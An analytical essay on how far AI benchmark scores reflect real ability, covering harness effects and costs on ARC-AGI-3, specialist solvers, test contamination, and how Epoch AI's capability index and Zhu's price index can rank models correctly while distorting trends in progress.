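The adapted harness raised the score and cut the cost at every level, so the higher scores didn't come from more inference compute, as they did for the o3 preview. A model that retains its plan doesn't have to work out the game again before each move. Even with reasoning effort set to "none", when Astra should have had little private reasoning to keep, the adapted harness added 61.5 points, so much of the benefit may come from how it handles the history of the game. ARC Prize bases each figure on a single run, so small differences, such as 98.6 against 99.9, aren't meaningful.

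These runs were still expensive, and every one cost more than the $10,000 limit in ARC Prize's testing policy. Human testers received $115 for a 90-minute session of about nine games, plus $5 per completed game, which comes to at most about $18 per game. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey written before the launch, expected the whole benchmark to have more than 150 games. Even if the Semi-Private set had 150, the $18,817 run would have cost about $125 per game, seven times as much as a person.

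The detailed costs are for September's GPT-6 Astra, not for GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored 100% in November. OpenAI says the newer model costs less than a third as much as its predecessor on tests of professional and scientific work, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI翻车！GPT-6.2 Astra被批“史上最差”，内部员工连夜弃用* (2026). If the same were true of these games, the perfect run would have cost roughly $6,000.

### Which of the two scores to use

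OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra with the 99.9% figure. The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, overcorrects by crediting only the harness. The same model scored 62.7% without the adapter, and scores on the standard harness had also risen quickly.

| Model | Reported | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | July 2026 | 0.4 | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8 | |
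| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.2 | |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 70.3 | 100 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December 2026 | 49.8 | 97.5 |

The score on the standard harness rose by about 70 points from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra, and that gain must come from changes in OpenAI's models. The adapter adds the other 30 points. OpenAI uses the same settings in ChatGPT and Codex, and a customer would normally have them switched on, so the adapter isn't a trick for these games. The Decoder quotes Chollet as accepting general-purpose settings "that were not developed for ARC-AGI-3" if the settings and cost are clearly reported. The 100% score is therefore more relevant for someone deciding whether to use GPT-6.2 Astra.

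Comparing companies is harder, even when every model runs on the same software, because the standard harness discards memory that some models depend on more than others. Claude Fable 5.2 led on that harness with 79% according to reports in November, or 81.2% in Faisal's account of ARC Prize's December results, 9 to 11 points ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra. But Gemini 4 Argon loses 48 points without its adapter and GPT-6.2 Astra loses 30, so part of Fable's lead could come from performing better without that memory.

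Scores on the public games can be just as impressive while showing much less ability. Strands Agents, which makes software for building agents, reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% with its harness, compared with an official score of about 30%. *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set* (Bedi, 2026) describes an agent based on GPT-5.6 that won all 183 public levels. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 96.42 after learning from manuals that this agent had written. The benchmark is supposed to measure the ability to discover a game's rules, and a good guide makes that unnecessary. The hidden games rule out this kind of help unless they leak.

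### Evidence that the ability is real

The best scores are hard to explain by memory because the tasks are hidden, and the models also seem to learn as they play. In one game with parts that rotate and change length, GPT-6 Astra invented a shorthand for its notes, using entries such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" to record the order in which it planned to move the parts. Notes like these show the model working out how a particular game behaves and using that to plan.

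GPT-6 Astra also learned quickly by human standards. Before the launch, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and took the median number of actions among those who completed each level. Astra needed fewer actions than that median on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. Because the median leaves out people who didn't finish, it compares Astra with the more successful players. ARC Prize had expected people to stay more efficient than AI systems even after the systems could finish the games.

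*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) shows how a much weaker system can learn in this way. The system uses a compressed version of an open model with 176 billion parameters. For each game, the agent tries a few actions to test a guess about the rules, then records confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable programs in files that it can read later. The model's parameters don't change during the test games, so anything it learns about them must be stored in its context or files. The system scored 75.56 on ARC-AGI-3 in nine hours on a single graphics card, and 87.22 on ARC-AGI-2. Frieder credits many complementary choices in design, inference and training rather than any single component.

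### Evidence of practice on the format

Hiding the test puzzles doesn't prevent training on the test task, because a developer can collect or generate similar ones. Language models receive ARC grids as numbers, each standing for a colour. In its 2025 analysis, ARC Prize noted that a model's reasoning used the correct colours although the prompt hadn't mentioned them. Nothing about the number 3 suggests green, so this is good evidence that the model had seen ARC material in training. It doesn't show that any hidden puzzle had leaked, or how much the exposure raised the model's score.

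Vakde writes in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* that the training puzzles together contain every concept needed for the public evaluation puzzles, though each puzzle has a different rule. A developer can therefore prepare a system for these concepts without knowing how the test will combine them. Combining them correctly still takes skill, but a narrower skill than being able to learn anything a human can.

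The timing of the third version's scores fits both explanations. When it launched in March 2026, no model had practised on its games, and the leading models scored under 1%. Later models could train on the 25 public games and on any number of imitations. ARC Prize doesn't say in its report whether OpenAI did this. GPT-5.6 Sol's results also show that the standard harness lowered models' scores, so the early scores understate how well those models could learn. Training GPT-5.5 on a large set of similar games and retesting it on the hidden ones would give some idea of how much practice raises scores.

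### Small systems that do little else

Vakde's own system shows that a specialist can score high on the first version of ARC-AGI without general intelligence. Vakde trained a small network from scratch on ARC puzzles, including the example pairs from the test puzzles but not their answers. Training took an hour and a half on one consumer graphics card. The network solved 44% of the first version's public evaluation puzzles, at a total cost of 67 cents. GPT-4o, a general-purpose model, had scored 5% on the Semi-Private set, which is somewhat harder.

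The same system solved only 7% of the second version, but other specialised systems have done better. Faisal reports that a model with 76 million parameters, also trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the competition's public leaderboard. That is close to what Claude Opus 4.5 had scored on ARC Prize's own leaderboard a year earlier. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) describes a program with no neural network, which searches for short rules that reproduce the example grids. It solved 13.33% of the public puzzles at $0.000035 each.

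We would expect these results from puzzles that require reasoning but almost no facts. They show that ARC puzzles test a compressible skill, and that a solver can have much of it and still be useless for other work. They don't show that GPT-6.2 Astra is equally narrow, since Astra also writes software and does mathematics, and none of these three specialists comes near its score of 95.8%.

### Goals in a game and goals at work

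ARC Prize calls GPT-6 Astra's result meaningful progress towards generalisation but doesn't claim that the model is AGI. It points out that the games are small, behave the same way every time and have a definite end. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about language models, also found the result impressive. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he says the key unknown is how robust the ability is, and he expects many problems on open-ended real-world tasks.

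Early reactions to GPT-6.2 Astra give this doubt some support. To score 100% on ARC-AGI-3, a model has to work out the goal of each game without being told. Yet Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, judges that Astra can solve extremely hard problems but has great difficulty telling what a user wants. These are impressions rather than measurements, but a model could easily have one ability without the other. A player who guesses a game's goal correctly advances to the next level, which confirms the guess, while a customer who makes a vague request may not notice a misunderstanding until the work is finished.

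ARC Prize plans to launch a fourth version in early 2027, with tasks that require inventing new ideas. The first results will be especially informative about models released before the tasks are public, because developers won't have been able to train those models on the tasks. ARC Prize would need to test the models with both harnesses from the start, so that a low score caused by forgetting isn't mistaken for a lack of ability.

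## Capability indices: what happens when many benchmark scores are combined

A single benchmark can compare models only over a limited range of ability. On the second version of ARC-AGI, o3 scored close to zero and GPT-6.2 Astra close to 100%, so two models that are both much weaker than o3, or both stronger than Astra, would get nearly the same score. A capability index puts many benchmarks of different difficulty on one scale, so it can compare models that never took the same test. It also reduces the effect of inflation in any one benchmark. But if leaks or practice raise newer models' scores on many tests at once, an index can rank the models correctly and still exaggerate how fast they are improving.

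### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Epoch AI's index gives each model an ability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, and a slope, α. Epoch AI's *Methodology* links these to the score it expects a model to get:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

The formula comes from item response theory, which educational researchers developed to compare students who had taken different exams. A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. In log-odds the S-shaped curve becomes a straight line:

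log-odds of the score = α(C − D)

Each extra point of ability therefore adds α to the log-odds. ARC-AGI and WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning problems, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but ARC-AGI's slope is 0.21 and WeirdML's is 0.08. A model has to gain about 13 points of ability to climb from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, and about 35 to do so on WeirdML. The steeper test separates similar models better, but over a narrower range. It also has more influence on the index. If the two tests were equally noisy, an ARC-AGI score near 50% would have about seven times the weight of a WeirdML score near 50%, because the weight grows with the square of the slope.

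Epoch AI estimates the abilities, difficulties and slopes together by looking for the values that best reproduce the whole table of scores. A benchmark counts as difficult if models that do well elsewhere do badly on it. Epoch AI then sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, which fixes the scale for every other model. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to be included. New results can shift old values because Epoch AI refits everything together. GPT-4o, for instance, moved from 128.3 to 128.8 between two versions of the published table.

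The index combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Epoch AI looks for tests that are diverse, economically valuable, widely used and not yet saturated, and takes scores from its own runs, independent leaderboards and developers' reports. It acknowledges that developers can report scores selectively and optimise for particular benchmarks. It sees some evidence that developers of open models do more of this. If so, the gap between open and closed models is wider than the index shows.

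Anthropic adapted Epoch AI's software to build its own capability index. *Epoch AI*, an online profile of the organisation, says this index uses about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. Few models have scores on both the internal and the public tests, so a score on Anthropic's index isn't directly comparable with one on Epoch AI's.

### Three models and two benchmarks

Suppose that three models came out a year apart, with true abilities of 130, 140 and 150. They take two benchmarks with a slope of 0.1. The easier one has a difficulty of 135 and the harder one a difficulty of 150. The formula gives these scores, in per cent:

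| Model | True ability | Easier benchmark | Harder benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oldest | 130 | 38 | 12 |
| Middle | 140 | 62 | 27 |
| Newest | 150 | 82 | 50 |

Now suppose leaked questions raise the newest model's score on the harder benchmark from 50% to 70%. The log-odds of 70% are 0.85, so this benchmark alone gives an ability of 150 + 0.85/0.1 = 158.5. The easier benchmark still gives 150. Weighting the two equally puts the newest model at about 154.

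The ranking hasn't changed, but the latest year's apparent progress has grown from 10 points to 14. A plot of the three models would show progress speeding up by about 40% when it was actually steady.

With 40 benchmarks like these instead of two, the same leak would add only about 0.2 points. An index therefore protects well against an isolated leak, but much less against anything that raises a new model's scores on most tests at once, such as the practice on exam-style questions that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found in newer models.

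If inflation affects one of the two models that fix the scale, the error shows up in other models' values. GPT-5, for example, stays at 150 whatever happens to its scores. If leaks made GPT-5's true lead of 20 points over Claude 3.5 Sonnet look like 22, Epoch AI's scaling would shrink the lead back to 20, and a model that belonged at 160 would appear at about 157.

### Zhu's price index

In a study of AI prices, dropping suspect benchmarks left the ranking of models almost untouched and cut an estimated trend by more than half. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, set out to measure how fast the price of AI falls when quality stays constant. Following individual models misses most of the fall, because companies rarely cut the price of a model already on sale. They bring out a better one at a similar price. Zhu therefore fitted a regression of the kind economists use for computers:

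log p = a + βC + δ

Here p is a model's list price per token, C is its ability, and β is how much more sellers charge for each extra unit of ability. The last term, δ, changes each month and tracks the price of a fixed level of ability. If δ falls by 0.5 in a year, the same ability costs about 39% less.

Zhu estimated the abilities of 782 models from 4,605 scores on 64 benchmarks, using nearly the same formula as Epoch AI. Ten benchmarks, called anchors, link the older models to the newer ones. Zhu could check nine of these to see whether models of similar ability but different release years did equally well on them, and six failed. Leaked test questions would produce this pattern, because later models have had more chance to train on an old test, but generations of models also differ in other ways.

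Zhu then removed the six and estimated everything again. Across 496 models, the old and new ability estimates had a rank correlation of 0.998, where 1 would mean an identical order. The table shows the yearly fall in log price from January 2025 to July 2026, under three ways of treating the uncertainty in the ability estimates.

| Treatment of uncertainty | All ten anchors | Without the flagged six | Difference |
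|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore it | 0.89 | 0.38 | 0.51 |
| Shrink imprecise estimates towards the average | 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| Use random draws from the plausible range | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.17 |

In the first row, the yearly fall in price shrinks from 59% to 32%. Zhu had committed in advance to the method in the last row, where the difference could be due to chance (95% interval −0.32 to 0.67). But that method is known to understate the link between ability and price, so it would also understate any change in that link. The evidence for a large effect is good but not conclusive.

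The direction of the change comes from β, the price that the regression attached to each standard deviation of ability. Average list prices rose slightly over the period, by 0.07 a year in logs, so the whole decline comes from the rising ability of the models on sale. Ability rose by about 1.5 standard deviations with or without the flagged benchmarks, but β roughly halved, from 1.00 to 0.48 in the first row.

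Suppose two models on sale in the same month differ by 1 in log price. β is 1 if the scale places them one standard deviation apart and 0.5 if it places them two apart, even though their ranking is the same. A rise in average ability of 1.5 standard deviations over a year and a half is then worth either 1.0 or 0.5 a year in log price. Subtracting the 0.07 by which list prices rose leaves 0.93 or 0.43, close to Zhu's 0.89 and 0.38.

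Removing six anchors also makes the ability estimates less precise, and random error in C biases β towards zero. This error is unlikely to be the main cause, because enough noise to halve β would also have changed the ranking substantially. But the list of benchmarks to remove came from Zhu's own check, so the result can't confirm that those benchmarks leaked. It does show that two scales can produce almost the same ranking but trend estimates that differ by a factor of two.

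The price of a completed task depends on how many tokens the model uses as well as the price of each token. Zhu could not clearly show that this price had fallen at constant quality, mainly because the only data on how many tokens each model needs date from the summer of 2026.

### The 2024 speed-up

Epoch AI's index began rising nearly twice as fast in April 2024. Epoch AI notes that growth in METR's time horizon also sped up, by 40%, in October of that year. The two measures use different tasks, so these accelerations seem to lend each other some support.

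Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that both could also share a flaw. The many new benchmarks released from 2024 onwards mostly test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which are what reasoning models do best. If the mix of tests tilts towards the newest models' strengths, their score for general ability rises faster than it would on a fixed mix. Lewis found that benchmarks released since 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep, on average, as older ones. WeirdML, which has a shallow slope, was the only measure in Epoch AI's cross-checks to show no speed-up.

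METR's test suite may have a similar break between sets of tasks. It combines very short software tasks with much longer ones, and measured progress speeds up at about the point where models have mastered the short ones. Small improvements in each step have a larger effect on long tasks, so steady progress would look faster there.

Lewis calls this evidence far from conclusive. The newer benchmarks could be steeper because most of the data come from recent models, which score too close to 0% or 100% on many other tests to give a clear slope. Lewis also didn't refit the index on only the older or only the newer benchmarks, because with so little data, noise could hide a real speed-up.

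A simple stretch in the scale above 130 or so doesn't fit well with the separate speed-ups that nostalgebraist linked to reinforcement learning, OpenAI's in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025. If stretching were the cause, Anthropic's progress should have looked faster as soon as its models reached that range, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already passed 140 by February 2025, months before Anthropic's speed-up.

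A tilt towards reasoning tests fits better, because it would raise each company's scores from the time that company began to train heavily for reasoning. It would exaggerate the size of the two speed-ups but not change their dates. The models' reasoning would still have improved, but an index with more tests of translation, factual recall or writing would show a smaller jump.

### Sixfold yearly gains in efficiency

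*A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the index, also uses it to estimate how fast AI software improves. The researchers combined ability estimates for about 200 models with data on their training compute. They found that developers need around six times less training compute each year to reach the same ability.

In simplified form, the calculation splits ability into two parts:

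C = k · log₁₀ F + g · t

F is training compute, t is time in years, k is the ability gained from ten times more compute, and g is the ability gained from a year of better software. The compute required to reach a fixed ability C falls by a factor of 10^(g/k) each year. If it falls sixfold, g/k is about 0.78, so a year of better software adds a little more than three-quarters as much ability as ten times more compute.

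Stretching the whole scale would multiply g and k equally and leave the answer unchanged, but a drift in the mix of tests towards newer models' strengths would add to g alone and inflate the answer. If a quarter of g came from such drift, or from practice on test-like tasks, the true figure would be 6^0.75, or about 3.8. If half of g did, it would be about 2.4. These shares are invented, but Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that giving older and newer models equal practice removed most of the newer models' advantage on two benchmarks, so the correction may not be small.

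The estimate also counts only training compute. If a model scores higher by generating more reasoning tokens, the improvement looks like a gain in software efficiency, although users pay for the extra tokens. Epoch AI's table lists o3 and GPT-5 at their "high" reasoning settings, so some of the sixfold gain probably reflects costs that moved from the developer to the user.

Ho and colleagues hope the index can give early warning if AI systems begin to speed up AI research. In simulated data, they could detect a doubling of the pace of progress within two to three months. In practice, new benchmarks that happened to suit the latest models could make progress appear to speed up in the same way.

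### One ability or several

Giving each model a single number makes sense only if scores on different tests rise and fall together, and they mostly do. Zhu found a rank correlation of about 0.81 for a typical pair of anchor benchmarks. The correlation was weakest between GSM8K's word problems and older knowledge tests, which suggests that the two kinds of test measure partly different things.

Zhu also looked for other abilities in the variation that general ability doesn't explain, but too few models had taken the same tests to tell how many there are. Results on individual questions fit a single general ability much less closely than overall scores did. On five benchmarks with public question-by-question results, models' rankings had a typical correlation of 0.73 with general ability, but on chess puzzles the correlation was only 0.10. Recall of rare facts, which Li measured, is probably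 another partly separate ability.

Epoch AI's separate indices for mathematics and software engineering can rank models in a different order from the overall index. A score of 170 on the mathematics index means that a model does as well on mathematics tests as expected of a model with an overall score of 170. Claude Fable 5.1 beat GPT-6 Astra on software but trailed it overall, by 164 to 166 according to Lee. Adding a few software benchmarks to the overall index could therefore have put Fable ahead without any change in either model.

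### Whether the units are equal

A trend line on an index assumes that 10 points mean the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale. Lewis objects that nobody can show this for any measure of AI ability. Benchmarks can roughly rank models, but the distances between them depend on assumptions. Similarly, someone who gets 6 out of 10 on a maths test is probably better at maths than someone who gets 4, but it would be absurd to call them 50% better.

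Epoch AI's index converts benchmark scores into ability mainly through a logistic curve. On this curve, a rise from 50% to 88% counts as twice the gain in ability of a rise from 27% to 50%. The index assumes the same basic curve shape for chess puzzles, science questions and coding tasks. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line with cut-off ends, according to Lewis's footnotes in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*. It fitted about equally well (R² of 0.868, against 0.864 for the logistic curve), so the data don't single out the logistic curve.

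The same results can look like explosive or steady progress, depending on the units. METR estimated a time horizon of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6. The gain of 426 minutes is larger than Opus 4.5's entire time horizon, but it amounts to about 1.3 doublings. When Epoch AI launched its index, it reported that a doubling of the time horizon corresponded to roughly 5 points, which would make the same update worth 6 or 7 points.

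Epoch AI says that its scale is linear in that a 10-point jump should, in theory, be equally impressive anywhere on it, but that other things people care about need not rise in step with the index. In Ho and colleagues' framework, GPT-5 may have improved on GPT-4 by twice as much as GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3, although many people had found the later jump less impressive. The researchers suggested that a series of releases in between had made the jump seem smaller, or that there was too little data on early models.

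Several readers replied to Lewis. One pointed out that temperature has the same problem, since two kinds of thermometer can agree at the freezing and boiling points and differ in between. On this view, scientists and engineers choose a scale because it helps them predict something they need to know, and they keep checking that it still does. Another reader wrote that nearly everyone who works on these measures already agrees with Lewis.

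The reply about temperature is a good defence of using an index, but it doesn't establish that this one has equal units. Lewis accepts that the broad picture is fairly safe, because index values have a correlation of about 0.97 with the models' rank order. That gives little reassurance about rates of progress, since Zhu found an even higher correlation alongside a halved trend. Judging which of two models is better, or how much less compute a new model needs to match an old one, requires only the rank order. A claim that progress has doubled its speed also depends on the distances between index values, so it deserves much less confidence.

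### Equal on the index, 17 points apart at work

If an index predicts something useful, models with equal scores should do about equally well on real work. Epoch AI has begun to test this on jobs its staff regularly do, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and judges the results by the standard it expects of employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October 2026 that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

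In the following month's round, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, which roughly tie at the top of the index. But on Epoch AI's work, Astra averaged 65% and Fable scored 17 points higher. None of the six met the employee standard on any task. On research tasks, they reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble picking out the key findings.

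Hong and colleagues give several reasons why benchmark scores differ from performance at work. Benchmark makers often base difficulty on what earlier AI systems could do rather than on what people can do. They favour tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train for the test. Any of these could hide a difference between two models. Astra's reported trouble working out what a user wants would also matter more in an office than in a mathematics exam.

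The index formula gives a rough size for the disagreement. If Epoch AI's work were a benchmark, the gap between 65% and 82% would correspond to about 4 points of ability with a slope as steep as ARC-AGI's, or about 11 with one as shallow as WeirdML's. The 90% intervals for leading models in Epoch AI's published table are typically several points wide, so a 4-point difference might not show up in the index. An 11-point difference would mean that Fable has abilities the 41 benchmarks largely don't measure. One organisation's tasks are too few to establish which estimate is closer, and a customer whose work is more like mathematics might find a gap in the opposite direction.
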